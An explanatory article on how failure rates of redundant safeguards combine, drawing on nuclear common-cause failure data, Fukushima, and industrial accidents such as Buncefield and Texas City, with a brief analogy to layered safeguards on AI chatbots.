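# How often layered safeguards fail, in established engineering and in AI systems

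## Safeguard layers and how their failure rates combine

Defence in depth means placing several protections between a hazard and the harm it could cause, so that one can fail without an accident. It is standard in nuclear power and in most other industries where a mistake can kill people, and AI developers have adopted it too. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) notes that Google DeepMind appeals to defence in depth in its plans against misuse, and that OpenAI lists it among the core principles of its safety work. The case for it is that if one protection fails rarely, two should fail together far more rarely. How much more rarely depends on whether their failures tend to coincide, which is much harder to find out than how often each one fails.

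### What counts as a layer

A safeguard layer is a protection meant to stop or limit harm by itself if the others fail. Suppose a nuclear plant loses the pumps that normally feed water to its steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. Separate auxiliary pumps then start and supply the water instead. If those fail and the core overheats, a sealed containment building holds back the radioactive material. If the building leaks, officials evacuate the area under an emergency plan.

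An AI company that wants to keep its chatbot from helping someone build a weapon might layer its safeguards in a similar way. It trains the model to refuse such requests. It adds a classifier, a model that labels inputs or outputs as allowed or disallowed, and blocks the disallowed ones. It also uses a monitor, which can be a program, another model or a person, to watch the system's behaviour and raise an alarm or stop the system. Staff who receive an alarm can then close the user's account or shut the system down.

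A monitor that can stop the system is a layer by itself, but one that only raises an alarm depends on a person to act. The monitor and the human response then make up a single layer, which fails if either part does. If the monitor misses 1 dangerous case in 10, and staff react too late to 1 alarm in 10, the layer fails in 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 of dangerous cases, almost twice as often as either part alone. A company that counted the two parts as separate layers and multiplied their failure rates would get 0.01, which is too low by a factor of 19.

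Layers also differ in what they do. Prevention keeps the harmful event from happening, detection reveals that it is happening, and mitigation limits the damage. In the plant, the auxiliary pumps prevent core damage and the containment building mitigates it. In the chatbot, refusal training and the blocking classifier are prevention, the monitor is detection, and closing the account is mitigation, because the user may already have received something useful. The psychologist James Reason made a similar division in *Human error* (2000), which discusses medical accidents. He argued that organisations should limit dangerous errors and, because this never fully works, also build systems that contain the effects of the errors that remain. Failure rates are harder to define for mitigation, because a mitigation layer can partly work. Someone has to decide, for example, how large a leak from the containment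 building counts as a failure.

The rate itself can take two forms. A demand is an occasion on which a layer has to work, and the probability of failure on demand is the share of demands on which it does not do its job. The alternative is a rate per hour. IAEA's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992), a manual from the International Atomic Energy Agency, allows for both, because a backup pump can refuse to start or can start and then break down. Say that a pump fails to start on 1 demand in 1,000 and, once running, breaks down on average once in 10,000 hours. In an emergency that lasts 24 hours, the breakdowns contribute about 0.0024 and the failed starts 0.001, so most of the risk lies in the running. (A pump can also break while it stands idle and stay broken, unnoticed, until the next test.)

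Estimating the number of accidents from either figure requires knowing the number of demands. A layer that fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and faces two demands a year will fail about once in 500 years. A classifier with the same failure rate that faces 10,000 disallowed requests a day will let through about ten a day.

### From single rates to a joint rate

Two layers fail independently if knowing that one has failed leaves the chance that the other fails unchanged. In that case the product rule applies:

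P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

Here P(A) is the probability that layer A fails on a given demand, and P(B) is the same for layer B. The rule extends to any number of independent layers, and the probability that all of them fail shrinks quickly as layers are added. Dung and Mai compare a single safety technique that fails with probability 0.01 with a stack of ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the ten fail independently, the probability that all of them fail is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion.

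The general rule, which holds with or without independence, is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

where the last term is the probability that B fails on those demands on which A has failed. This is often not the number that a test of B produces. A developer who tries a classifier on a broad sample of weapons questions measures P(B). What matters behind a model trained to refuse is how the classifier does on the questions that got past the refusals, and those may well be the cleverly disguised ones.

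However their failures coincide, the layers all fail together no more often than the best single layer fails, because they can only all fail on a demand on which that layer fails. Dung and Mai's ten techniques reach this limit if their failures are perfectly correlated, and the stack then fails with probability 0.1, the same as for one technique. This limit is guaranteed only if the rates refer to the same demands and don't change when someone adds a layer. For example, if staff grow careless because a classifier now checks before they do, their old failure rate no longer applies.

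In the cases considered here, the joint failure rate can be as low as zero, because two layers may fail on entirely different demands and so never fail together. Three layers that each fail on 1 demand in 10 could therefore have a joint failure rate anywhere between 0 and 1 in 10. The product rule gives 1 in 1,000, but the individual rates alone don't justify choosing that figure over any other in the range.

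### A worked example and the beta factor

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures come from a cause that disables all three at once, such as a power cut, and that the remaining failures are independent. Each layer still fails on 1 demand in 10, so a test of any one layer would give the same result as before. The shared cause strikes with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Each layer fails for reasons of its own with probability 0.09. The joint rate is then

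0.01 + 0.09³ = 0.01 + 0.000729 ≈ 0.0107

or about 1 in 93, roughly eleven times worse than the 1 in 1,000 that independence would give. (The sum treats the shared and the separate failures as if they never overlapped. A stricter calculation differs only from the fifth decimal place on and still gives 1 in 93.) Nearly all of the total comes from the shared cause.

Under the general rule, the extra failures come from the later layers, which are more likely to fail once the earlier ones have. The first layer fails with probability 0.1. Given that failure, the second fails with probability 0.18, because the first failure makes it more likely that the shared cause is present. Given that both have failed, the third fails with probability 0.59, so it works in only about four in ten of the cases that reach it.

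The beta factor is the fraction of a component's failures that also disable its redundant partners. The example uses 0.1, the value the IAEA suggested as a cautious default for components with little or no failure data. The table gives the joint failure rate for other beta factors, with each layer still failing on 1 demand in 10.

| Beta factor | Three layers all fail | Four layers all fail |
|---|---|---|
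| 0 (independent) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 508 | 1 in 912 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 93 | 1 in 99 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 49 | 1 in 50 |
| 1 (fully shared) | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |

If even one in a hundred of each layer's failures is shared, three layers fail together about twice as often as they would if they were independent. Once shared failures dominate, adding layers of the same kind barely lowers the joint failure rate. With a beta factor (the shared fraction) of 0.1, a fourth layer lowers the rate from 1 in 93 to 1 in 99, whereas halving the beta factor of the original three would lower it to 1 in 171. Dung and Mai apply the same reasoning to research, concluding that a technique with unusual weaknesses can be worth more than a more reliable one that fails where the others fail.

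The beta factor is a simplification, since a shared cause may disable two layers and spare the third. The fuller model in the IAEA manual gives each case its own probability. For three similar components, Q₁ is the probability that one particular component fails alone, Q₂ that a particular pair fails together, and Q₃ that all three do. The total failure probability of any one component is then

Q = Q₁ + 2Q₂ + Q₃

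with the factor 2 because each component belongs to two pairs. The worked example sets Q₂ to zero, which makes the beta factor Q₃ divided by Q. When partial failures do occur, leaving them out makes the system look safer than it is, although the manual adds that their contribution to reactor core damage is usually low.

### The Swiss cheese model

Most people who know these ideas from outside engineering know them through Reason's Swiss cheese model, in which each safeguard layer is a slice of cheese and its weaknesses are the holes. A hole in one slice normally does no harm, because the next slice is solid at that point. An accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up and a hazard passes through. The holes open, close and move about, and Reason traced them to two sources. Active failures are slips and rule violations by the people operating the system. Latent conditions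 are weaknesses left by earlier decisions of designers or managers, such as understaffing or an alarm nobody trusts, and they can remain for years. According to *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020), the nuclear engineer John Wreathall sketched the overlapping planes on a pub napkin in 1987 and Reason added the holes.

The main criticism of the Swiss cheese model is that it shows holes without explaining why they line up. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) summarised the usual reading, in which holes open and close at random and a hazard gets through when they happen to align, which is the product rule in pictorial form. The engineer Nancy Leveson objected that the model assumes independent barriers and leaves the alignment partly to chance. Safeguard's *Pure Reason* similarly criticises the image as static because it leaves out the slow erosion of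 safety margins, although Reason once drew a mouse nibbling at one of the slices.

Surgery on the wrong side of a patient shows what the random reading misses. AHRQ's *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes three checks against this error: labels on the X-rays, a mark that the surgeon makes on the patient's body when they first meet, and a review of the records and the mark in the operating room. In an emergency, haste can make all three fail together. The technician mislabels the film, the patient is unconscious and nobody marks the site, and the surgeon first sees the patient on the operating table.

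The model's defenders mostly accept this and say that it was built for a different purpose. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins, replying to Leveson in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason* (2023), describes the model as a tool for finding "but-for" causes, meaning failures without which the accident would not have happened, so that someone can correct them before the next accident. An investigator can do this without knowing how likely the combination of failures was. Hopkins concedes that barriers are often not fully independent but says that this is not a fault of the model. Reason himself said that "it was never intended to be a scientific model on that level" (quoted in Larouzee and Le Coze).

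That seems a fair defence of the model as a guide for investigators, and Reason's text is better than the drawing, since a latent condition such as understaffing can weaken several layers at once. But it also means that nobody should read a failure rate off the drawing, because four slices are compatible with every row of the table above.

Safeguards can fail together when the same cause affects them all. The IAEA manual gives the example of a pump that fails because moisture has got into its control cabinet. Maintenance staff had not sealed the cabinet properly, which did no harm until a steam leak made the room humid. Several pumps would fail together this way only if staff had sealed several cabinets badly and the same steam reached them all. Shared locations, designs and maintenance procedures make this more likely. Using different types of equipment helps only if the cause does not affect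 every type. At the Surry nuclear plant in Virginia, analysts found that steam could disable all three lines of the auxiliary feedwater system, although electric motors drove two of the pumps and a turbine drove the third.

An analysis of this kind can show that a shared cause exists, but not whether it accounts for 1% or 20% of the failures. In the table, the failure rate of three layers changes tenfold between those two values. Assessing a real set of safeguards therefore requires an estimate of how large the shared part is, and evidence for that estimate.

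## Backup systems in nuclear power plants

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and most plants need electric pumps to carry that heat away. If the grid fails, emergency diesel generators supply the power. A reactor normally has at least two, because either can fail, and engineers have recorded for decades how often one fails and how often both do. (Two diesels are duplicates within one safeguard layer, but the same arithmetic applies to separate layers.) In US records from 2006 to 2020, about 1 in 100 diesel failures disabled both generators of a pair, far below the 1 in 10 that the IAEA suggested as a cautious default. But this estimate rests on very few double failures and covers only causes that act within one system of one reactor, which excludes events like the flood that led to three meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011.

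### Collecting the events

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps a database of common-cause failures, in which one shared cause disables two or more components. Analysts at the Idaho National Laboratory search the failure reports that plants file for events that meet four conditions, listed in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022). First, two or more components in the same system of the same plant must fail or degrade. Second, they must do so close enough together in time to put the system's task in doubt. Third, the failures must share a single cause that could also affect the other components in the group. Fourth, that cause must not be the failure of other equipment, such as a shared power supply, because risk models treat such dependencies separately.

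Whether a report meets these conditions is partly a matter of judgement. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimations* (Marshall, Rasmuson and Mosleh, 1998) describes how two analysts reviewed every event for the NRC's first set of estimates, followed by a risk analyst and an outside expert. It still lists the analysts' interpretation of written descriptions that lacked detail as a source of uncertainty.

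One country's plants produce few common-cause failures, so nine countries pool their records in the International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE). Their 202 reactors make up nearly half of the world's total. As Chatri, Azhar and colleagues (2026) explain in *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project*, a country that submits its complete records on diesel generators for a given period receives the other members' records for that period, however few events it had. Members also record how long they observed each group of similar components, so failure rates can be calculated. All the diesel generators in a group failed together 36 times in 7,259 group-years, or about once in 200 years of observing one group. All the centrifugal pumps in a group failed together 48 times in 40,242 group-years, or about once in 840 years. Such a failure does harm only if the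 plant needs the equipment at that moment.

Pooling data is difficult because plants differ in design and maintenance, and because one country may require reports of minor damage that another does not. In trial calculations for diesels and pumps, ICDE analysts had to discard some of the data and found that some data sets mixed groups with clearly different failure rates.

### Grading partial failures

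Most recorded events are partial failures. Of the 2,197 events in the ICDE database, 173 disabled every component in the group and 267 disabled at least two but not all. In the other 80%, at most one component had failed outright and the rest were degraded, like a pump that still runs but leaks. Excluding these events would discard most of the evidence, and counting them as full failures would overstate the risk.

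Analysts therefore describe each event by an impact vector, a list of the probabilities that exactly one component, exactly two, and so on would have failed if the plant had needed them. If all three pumps in a group fail, the vector is [0, 0, 1]. If one pump fails and analysts give each of the other two a 1 in 10 chance of failing, the probability that only one pump would have failed is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The probability is 0.18 for exactly two pumps and 0.01 for all three, so the vector is [0.81, 0.18, 0.01]. Analysts can also give an event less weight if the failures were far apart in time or may not have had the same cause.

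Analysts also have to adapt events at plants with five diesel generators to plants with two. Degonish (2026), in *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates*, lists a maintenance error from 2008 that disabled one of five generators and degraded the other four, leaving each with a 1 in 10 chance of failing. A pair chosen at random from the five includes the disabled generator with probability 2/5, and the other generator then fails with probability 0.1. Otherwise both are degraded, and both fail with probability 0.01. For a plant with two generators, the event therefore counts as 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.046 of a double failure.

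Applying failure data from a small group of components to a larger one requires a guess, because nobody saw whether the extra components would have failed too. The NRC's analysts once assumed a probability of 0.85 that each extra component would also have failed. In 2003 they concluded that this was very conservative and lowered it to 0.5.

### The alpha-factor model

With the events graded, the analysts can estimate how often failures are shared. The NRC uses the alpha-factor model, which Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*. For a group of m components, the alpha factor for k failures is

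αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)

where nₖ is the number of failure events in which exactly k components failed. In a pair, α₂ is the share of failure events that disabled both.

Degonish works this out for diesels that fail to start. US plants recorded 145.4 single failures between 2006 and 2020 and one double failure, which an inadequate procedure caused in 2009. The raw estimate is α₂ = 1 / 146.4 ≈ 0.0068. One event is very little to go on, so the analysts combine it with a prior, an estimate based on many kinds of components. This prior carries the weight of 0.469 double and 22.4 single failures, which gives

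α₂ = (1 + 0.469) / (146.4 + 22.869) ≈ 0.0087

If a second pair had failed at any time in those fifteen years, the result would have been about 0.0145, two-thirds higher.

Degonish takes the probability that a given diesel generator fails to start as 0.00222, or 1 in 450. If failures were independent, both generators in a pair would fail on about 1 demand in 203,000. Shared failures add a probability of 0.0087 × 0.00222 ≈ 0.0000193, with α₂ serving as the beta factor. Including double failures that happen by chance, the total is about 1 in 41,000. This is about five times the rate expected under independence, although 99% of failure events involve only one generator.

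The calculation assumes that crews test one diesel at a time and check the second only if the first fails. US rules require roughly this. A shared fault then has two chances to be found in each round of tests, so the same number of recorded double failures implies roughly half the joint failure rate it would if crews tested both diesels together. Degonish notes that the US event records generally omit which method a plant used. The ICDE records include it.

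### Current values and their uncertainty

The table gives Ma and Kvarfordt's estimates for pairs of components. Their figure for diesels failing to start is slightly lower than the one above because they counted slightly more single failures.

| Failure | Common-cause events, 2006–2020 | Share of failure events that disable both | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel generator does not start | 1 | 0.8% | 0.09% to 2.2% |
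| Diesel generator stops while running | 3 | 1.4% | 0.2% to 3.3% |
| Motor-driven pump does not start | 4 | 1.1% | 0.2% to 2.6% |
| Motor-driven pump stops within an hour | 0 | 0.8% | 0.002% to 3.3% |

The 0.8% in the last row depends heavily on the prior. No pumps failed together in this way, so the figure is the general estimate for all components, about 2%, lowered to account for 32.5 single failures. The figure is much higher for some other equipment. For example, when extreme environmental conditions clog the moving screens that keep debris out of the cooling water, both screens of a pair clog in about 15% of cases.

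Because strainers and pumps differ so much, Ma, Zhang and colleagues report newer estimates that give each type of component its own prior. The separate priors lower the values for pumps and generators by about 10% to 70% and raise those for strainers. The researchers recommend the newer estimates over the ones in the table until the next update, planned for 2026 with data from 2011 to 2025.

That update will have fewer events to draw on. US plants recorded 33 common-cause events a year between 1997 and 2001 and about 3 a year between 2017 and 2020. Events that disabled a whole group fell from 5 a year to one every two years. This decline doesn't by itself mean that alpha factors have fallen, because they would stay the same if single failures became rarer at the same pace. Ma, Zhang and colleagues warn that the shortage of events may eventually require a new method of estimation.

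*Update of the Common Cause Failure Reliability Data Book* (Håkansson and Johanson, 2022) uses Swedish, Finnish and German records. It puts the average rate at which both diesels of a pair fail to start at about a tenth of the rate for a single diesel, roughly ten times the US share. Part of the gap may come from how Håkansson and Johanson graded damaged components, which they describe as conservative compared with expert judgement, and the rate for single diesels comes from a separate source. More importantly, the upper end of their 90% interval is more than 700,000 times the lower end, so the US value is well within it.

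In the reported figures, all four diesel generators in a group of four failed together, on average, about a tenth as often as both generators in a group of two. The improvement would have been far larger if the generators had failed independently.

### What the shared causes are

In the US records since 1997, design is the most frequent cause of common-cause events, followed by human error. Among the events that disabled every component in a group, Ma and Kvarfordt found that environment was the most frequent cause, slightly ahead of human error and design. Faults inside the component, such as wear, came fourth. The ICDE countries similarly concluded that people's actions in designing and operating the equipment caused more complete failures than manufacturing defects did.

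Maintenance mistakes spread easily among duplicate components because the same people often service all of them. Chatri and colleagues examined 142 events that suggested a poor safety culture and traced about 77% to staff actions or inadequate procedures. They suggest having different people test and maintain the duplicates. In the European data, common-cause failures from design have become much rarer since 1990, while those from human error before an emergency have stayed almost constant.

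Håkansson and Johanson also compared the measured rates with those analysts would assume from standard models of human error. They estimated the probability that such errors leave four diesels unable to keep running at 0.00035, which is 35 times the 0.00001 from the models. The gap is large, though they caution that a proper comparison would require studying how individual plants' risk assessments use these numbers.

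The chance that a duplicate fails too also depends on the cause of the failure. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, α₂ is 1.1% overall but 3.5% for failures from environmental causes. Splitting the events by cause leaves even fewer in each group, and Ma, Zhang and colleagues consider the cause-specific figures less certain than the overall ones.

### Fukushima Daiichi

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the external power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Three of its six reactors were running and shut down automatically. Twelve of the plant's thirteen emergency diesel generators started, and the other was out of service for maintenance. Less than an hour later a tsunami about 14 metres high reached the site and left one generator working. The ground around Units 1 to 4 was only 10 metres above sea level.

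The generators failed for different reasons. Most of those serving Units 1 to 4 were in basements that filled with seawater. Two others, one for Unit 2 and one for Unit 4, were at ground level in a separate building. They were air-cooled, so they did not need the seawater pumps that the flood had wrecked. The water did not damage these generators, but it flooded the switchgear beneath them, which distributed their power. At Units 5 and 6, about 3 metres higher, several diesel generators stayed largely dry but lost equipment they relied on, such as their cooling pumps.

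The only generator that kept working was an air-cooled one at Unit 6, because it and enough of its switchgear stood above the water. Workers ran a cable from it to Unit 5, and both reactors, which had been shut down for inspection before the earthquake, reached a safe state. At Units 1 and 2, the flood also disabled the batteries that powered instruments and valves. Unit 3's batteries lasted for more than a day, but the cores of Units 1, 2 and 3 all melted.

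The plant therefore had some variety in its equipment. The air-cooled generators did not depend on seawater pumps, but only the one at Unit 6 had switchgear that escaped the flood. The other two relied on switchgear in a basement that flooded, which a check of the generators alone would have missed.

No alpha factor for diesels covers an event like the Fukushima flood. The NRC's records concern components in one system of one reactor, while the flood reached generators, switchgear, batteries and pumps at several reactors. ICDE has begun to collect events that affect more than one type of component, but by 2026 it had nine. The Idaho laboratory has planned a study of failures shared between reactors on one site, where analysts expect the coupling to be weaker in most cases. Risk assessments normally treat floods and earthquakes as separate hazards, each with its own estimated frequency and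 damage. The estimate for Fukushima therefore depends on how often a tsunami of that height occurs, which cannot be estimated from diesel failure records. The plant's owner, TEPCO, had prepared for a tsunami of about 6 metres. A calculation it commissioned in 2008 gave waves of up to 15.7 metres, but TEPCO asked for further study instead of building defences.

### Predicted and observed core damage

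Risk assessments combine all these failure rates into a core-damage frequency, the expected number of core-damaging accidents per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). The NRC uses 1 in 10,000 reactor-years as a benchmark. In 1975, the Reactor Safety Study, the first full assessment of this kind, estimated about 1 in 20,000. Calculations for some individual plants give 1 in 100,000 or less.

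The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years. Three accidents destroyed cores: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. That is one accident in about 6,700 reactor-years. Fukushima involved three reactors, so five cores were damaged, or one in about 4,000 reactor-years. Including the partial melting at Fermi 1 in the United States, Lucens in Switzerland and two reactors at Saint-Laurent in France, all between 1966 and 1980, would raise the count to nine, or one in about 2,200 reactor-years. Whether to include Lucens and Saint-Laurent is debatable, because Lucens was a small experimental plant and the damage at Saint-Laurent affected only a little of the fuel.

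If the three accidents in the narrow count are treated as random and independent, the 90% confidence interval for the accident rate runs from about 1 in 24,000 reactor-years to 1 in 2,600. A true rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce three or more accidents in 20,000 reactor-years about a third of the time. That chance falls to about 8% at a rate of 1 in 20,000, and to about 0.1% at 1 in 100,000. The record is therefore compatible with the NRC's benchmark, but it almost rules out the most optimistic figures as an average for all the reactors that have ever run. It is much weaker evidence about any particular plant.

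The sociologist John Downer thinks that experts dismiss this comparison too easily. *Disowning Fukushima* (2014) describes four ways in which they defended risk assessment after the accident. They said that the assessments had not failed, for instance because the tsunami exceeded what the plant was designed for, that a failure in Japan had no bearing on assessments elsewhere, or that the calculations were sound but people had broken the rules. Or they granted that the assessments had been flawed but said that the flaws had since been corrected. Downer objects that experts can give some version of these replies after any accident, since every accident has causes that someone can call exceptional. If experts exclude each accident for that reason, no number of accidents could count against the calculations.

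Nuclear plants and the rules governing them have changed. Chernobyl had an unusual design that became unstable at low power, and it lacked the kind of containment building that most Western reactors have. After Three Mile Island, operators revised their training and control rooms. After Fukushima, the NRC ordered US plants to keep portable pumps and generators that could cool the reactors if the installed equipment failed. The fall in common-cause events also suggests that today's plants are better than those of the 1990s.

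Both sides have a point, but anyone who leaves out an accident must also leave out the matching operating experience. Excluding Chernobyl because of its design means excluding the years that similar reactors ran safely. Counting only the period since the changes after Fukushima leaves roughly 6,000 reactor-years without a meltdown. If reactors still melted down once every 3,000 reactor-years on average, there would be about a 1 in 7 chance of no meltdowns in that period, so the record is still too short to confirm that the improvements brought the rate down to the benchmark. Downer's argument is a reason to distrust the predicted figures, but it doesn't supply better ones, and a past average is a poor guide to a plant that has fixed the fault behind a past accident.

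### Scoring the near misses

Meltdowns are too rare to learn from alone, so the NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor programme has examined less serious events since 1979. A precursor is an event in which some protections failed and the remaining ones prevented the accident. Analysts enter the event into a risk model of the plant, set the failure probability of everything that failed to 1 and calculate how likely core damage was given those failures. For an event such as a loss of grid power, the score is the probability of core damage given that the event happened. For equipment that was out of order for a while, the score is the increase in the probability of core damage over that time. The programme generally counts events that score at least 1 in a million as precursors and calls those that score at least 1 in 1,000 significant.

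Suppose that a crew finds one of two diesels unable to start and that it had been in this state for a month. With the values used above, the chance that the other diesel would also have failed to start rises from 0.0022 to about 0.011, because the two may share a fault. Say that the plant loses grid power once in 30 years, or with probability 0.0028 in a month, and that without either diesel the core is damaged 1 time in 10. The score is then 0.0028 × 0.011 × 0.1, or about 3 in a million, which makes the event a minor precursor. (The grid and core-damage figures are invented for the example.)

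Even if the second diesel started, the analysts assign it the ordinary chance of failure, because the purpose is to find out how close the plant came to an accident. They must also decide how much one failure raises the chance of another. The industry has objected that the alpha factors usually used for this combine all causes, so that a maintenance error at one plant raises the score partly because of floods and design faults elsewhere. Separate alpha factors for each cause would address this objection, but Ma, Zhang and colleagues advise against using them in these assessments for now, because the database's categories often don't match the fault an inspector has found and the data combine dissimilar equipment.

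Three Mile Island has a score of 1 because the core was damaged. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 2002, workers found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. That event scored about 6 in 1,000, and the programme found no other significant precursor in the next two decades.

Analysts can also estimate core-damage frequency by adding up the scores and dividing by the years of operation, which draws on far more events than the meltdowns alone. An early study for the NRC used this method for 1969 to 1979 and estimated roughly 2 to 5 in 1,000 reactor-years, at least 30 times the Reactor Safety Study's figure. An industry review described this estimate as much too high. Such totals depend heavily on a few large scores and on the models used to calculate them, so they are not an independent check on those models.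 For example, if a model leaves out flooding of the switchgear, an event in which water nearly reaches the switchgear will score too low.

In December 1999, a storm drove water over the dykes at the Blayais plant in south-western France and disabled safety pumps at two reactors. One reactor lost half of its essential cooling-water pumps, but the other half kept running. France then strengthened the flood defences at its plants. Eleven years after the Blayais flood, much of the switchgear at Fukushima Daiichi was still in basements near the sea, despite that warning.

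## Blowout preventers and industrial shutdown systems

Many safeguards on oil rigs and at refineries and fuel depots sit idle nearly all the time, like a nuclear plant's diesel generators. A valve that should close when a tank is nearly full may not move for months. If it seizes, nobody can tell by looking at it. A fault like this, which stays unnoticed until the safeguard is tested or needed, is called a dormant failure.

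Engineers estimate a device's reliability from how often it breaks and how often someone tests it, so the estimate's accuracy depends on the quality of the tests. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005, a safety switch did not work because technicians had not secured it properly after testing it. On the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in 2010, both halves of a duplicated emergency system had faults that routine tests could not detect.

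### Layer-of-protection analysis

Companies often use layer-of-protection analysis to decide how many safeguards a hazard needs. The analyst picks an initiating event, estimates how often it happens and multiplies that rate by the failure probability of each layer that could stop it from causing an accident. If the resulting accident rate is higher than the company tolerates, the analyst adds or improves a layer and repeats the calculation.

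Suppose the normal controls of a fuel tank fail once in 10 years in a way that would overfill it. An operator responding to an alarm fails to prevent the overflow 1 time in 10, and an automatic shut-off valve fails 1 time in 100. The tank then overflows 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times per year, or once in 10,000 years. A company that tolerates only one overflow in 100,000 years would need another layer that fails 1 time in 10.

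Analysts usually assume a layer has a failure probability of 0.1, or 0.01 for a well-maintained device built for the purpose, and expect detailed evidence for anything lower. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014), an investigation of the Deepwater Horizon accident, analysts can count a layer as a safeguard only if it is independent of the initiating event and of the other layers, it prevents the harm when it works as designed, and its performance can be checked. Training matters for safety but usually doesn't qualify, because poor training may cause the initiating event.

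International standards sort the failure probabilities of automatic systems into four safety integrity levels. Level 1 covers probabilities from 1 in 10 down to 1 in 100, level 2 from 1 in 100 down to 1 in 1,000, and so on up to level 4, which ends at 1 in 100,000. A device's level depends on how its owner maintains and tests it, so a device that leaves the factory at level 2 can fall below that level in service.

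### How testing limits dormant failures

Take a device that breaks at a constant rate λ without giving any sign, and a crew that tests it at intervals of length τ and immediately repairs whatever it finds. Right after a test the device works. At time t after the test it is broken with probability 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt as long as λt is small. The probability climbs to about λτ just before the next test. An emergency can come at any point in the interval, so the average probability of failure on demand is half of that:

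PFD = λτ/2

With λ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour (one failure in about 57 years) and yearly tests (τ = 8,760 hours), the result is 0.0088, or 1 in 114, which is just low enough for level 2.

Now add a second device of the same kind, either of which can do the job. If the two fail independently, both are broken at time t with probability (λt)². The average of t² over the interval is τ²/3, so the pair fails with probability

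(λτ)²/3 ≈ 0.0001

or about 1 in 9,800, which is 86 times better than one device. (Squaring the average for one device would give (λτ)²/4. That is too optimistic, because a crew that tests both devices on the same day also leaves both at their least reliable at the same time.)

Some failures are shared, however. If β is the beta factor, these occur at the rate βλ and stay hidden until the next test, just like the failures of a single device. They add βλτ/2, and the total is approximately

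PFD of the pair ≈ (λτ)²/3 + βλτ/2

With β = 5%, which lies between the roughly 1% in US nuclear records for pairs of diesels and the IAEA's cautious default of 10%, the second term is 0.00044. The pair now fails about 1 time in 1,850. It is 16 times better than one device instead of 86, and shared failures account for four-fifths of what remains. (A stricter formula multiplies the first term by (1 − β)², which hardly changes the result.)

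| Time between tests | One device | Pair, independent | Pair, β = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 in 457 | 1 in 156,000 | 1 in 8,600 |
| 1 year | 1 in 114 | 1 in 9,800 | 1 in 1,850 |
| 5 years | 1 in 23 | 1 in 390 | 1 in 210 |

More frequent testing makes the pair more reliable, but it does little to increase the pair's advantage over one device. If the devices failed independently, going from yearly to quarterly tests would raise that advantage from 86 times to about 340. With shared failures, it rises only from 16 to 19 times and cannot exceed 1/β, which is 20 here.

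If the crew tests the two devices six months apart, and checks the other whenever it finds one broken, a shared fault can last six months at most. This lowers the pair's failure probability to about 1 in 3,500 with hardly any extra work.

These formulas assume that a test finds every fault. If the yearly test finds only 90% of faults and the rest stay hidden until an overhaul every ten years, the failure probability for one device is 0.9 × 0.0088 + 0.1 × 0.088 ≈ 0.017, or 1 in 60. The 10% of faults that the test misses contribute more to this probability than the other 90%, and the device drops to level 1.

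A high-level alarm at BP's Texas City refinery did not sound when staff overfilled a process unit in 2005, and the release that followed led to an explosion. Technicians had tested the alarm every six months, typically by pushing up its float with a metal rod. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, this method hid a defect in the float that a test with rising liquid, which the manufacturer had recommended, could have revealed.

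Testing can also reduce protection. A device gives no protection while it is switched off for a test, and the same is true of an AI model's safeguards when developers disable them to measure what the model can do. A device can also be left off by mistake afterwards. If technicians leave the device in the example disabled after 1 test in 50, and nobody notices until the next test, they add 0.02 to its failure probability, more than twice what all the ordinary faults contribute.

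### Buncefield

On the night of 10 December 2005, a pipeline was delivering petrol to Tank 912 at the Buncefield depot, north of London. A gauge displayed the fuel level in the control room and had alarms set at three successive heights. A separate high-level switch above these should have sounded a final alarm and closed the pipeline valves automatically.

The gauge stuck at 3:05 in the morning. The level on the screen stopped rising, so none of the three alarms sounded. The supervisors relied on those alarms to control the filling. The high-level switch also failed to operate. Petrol began to spill from the tank's roof at 5:37 and formed a cloud about 360 metres across, which exploded soon after 6:00. More than 40 people were injured, and the fire lasted five days. Nobody died, but there might have been far more casualties on a working day, because the cloud had spread towards a large industrial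 estate.

*Buncefield*, the official account of the causes by Britain's regulator for major industrial hazards, the COMAH Competent Authority, traces the switch's failure to a test lever. Technicians raised the lever to test the switch and then had to return it to horizontal. If it dropped below horizontal, the switch could not respond to a full tank. The lower position existed only so that the same design could also detect low fuel levels, which Tank 912 did not need. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever in place, but the installers left it off because they thought it was there to prevent tampering. The supplier had not told them otherwise. After the accident, the manufacturer added a pin that stops the lever from dropping.

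The gauge had been failing visibly, sticking 14 times since the end of August, or about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again, and sometimes called the maintenance contractor, who never found the cause. The 14 failures were not in the depot's electronic defect log, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck.

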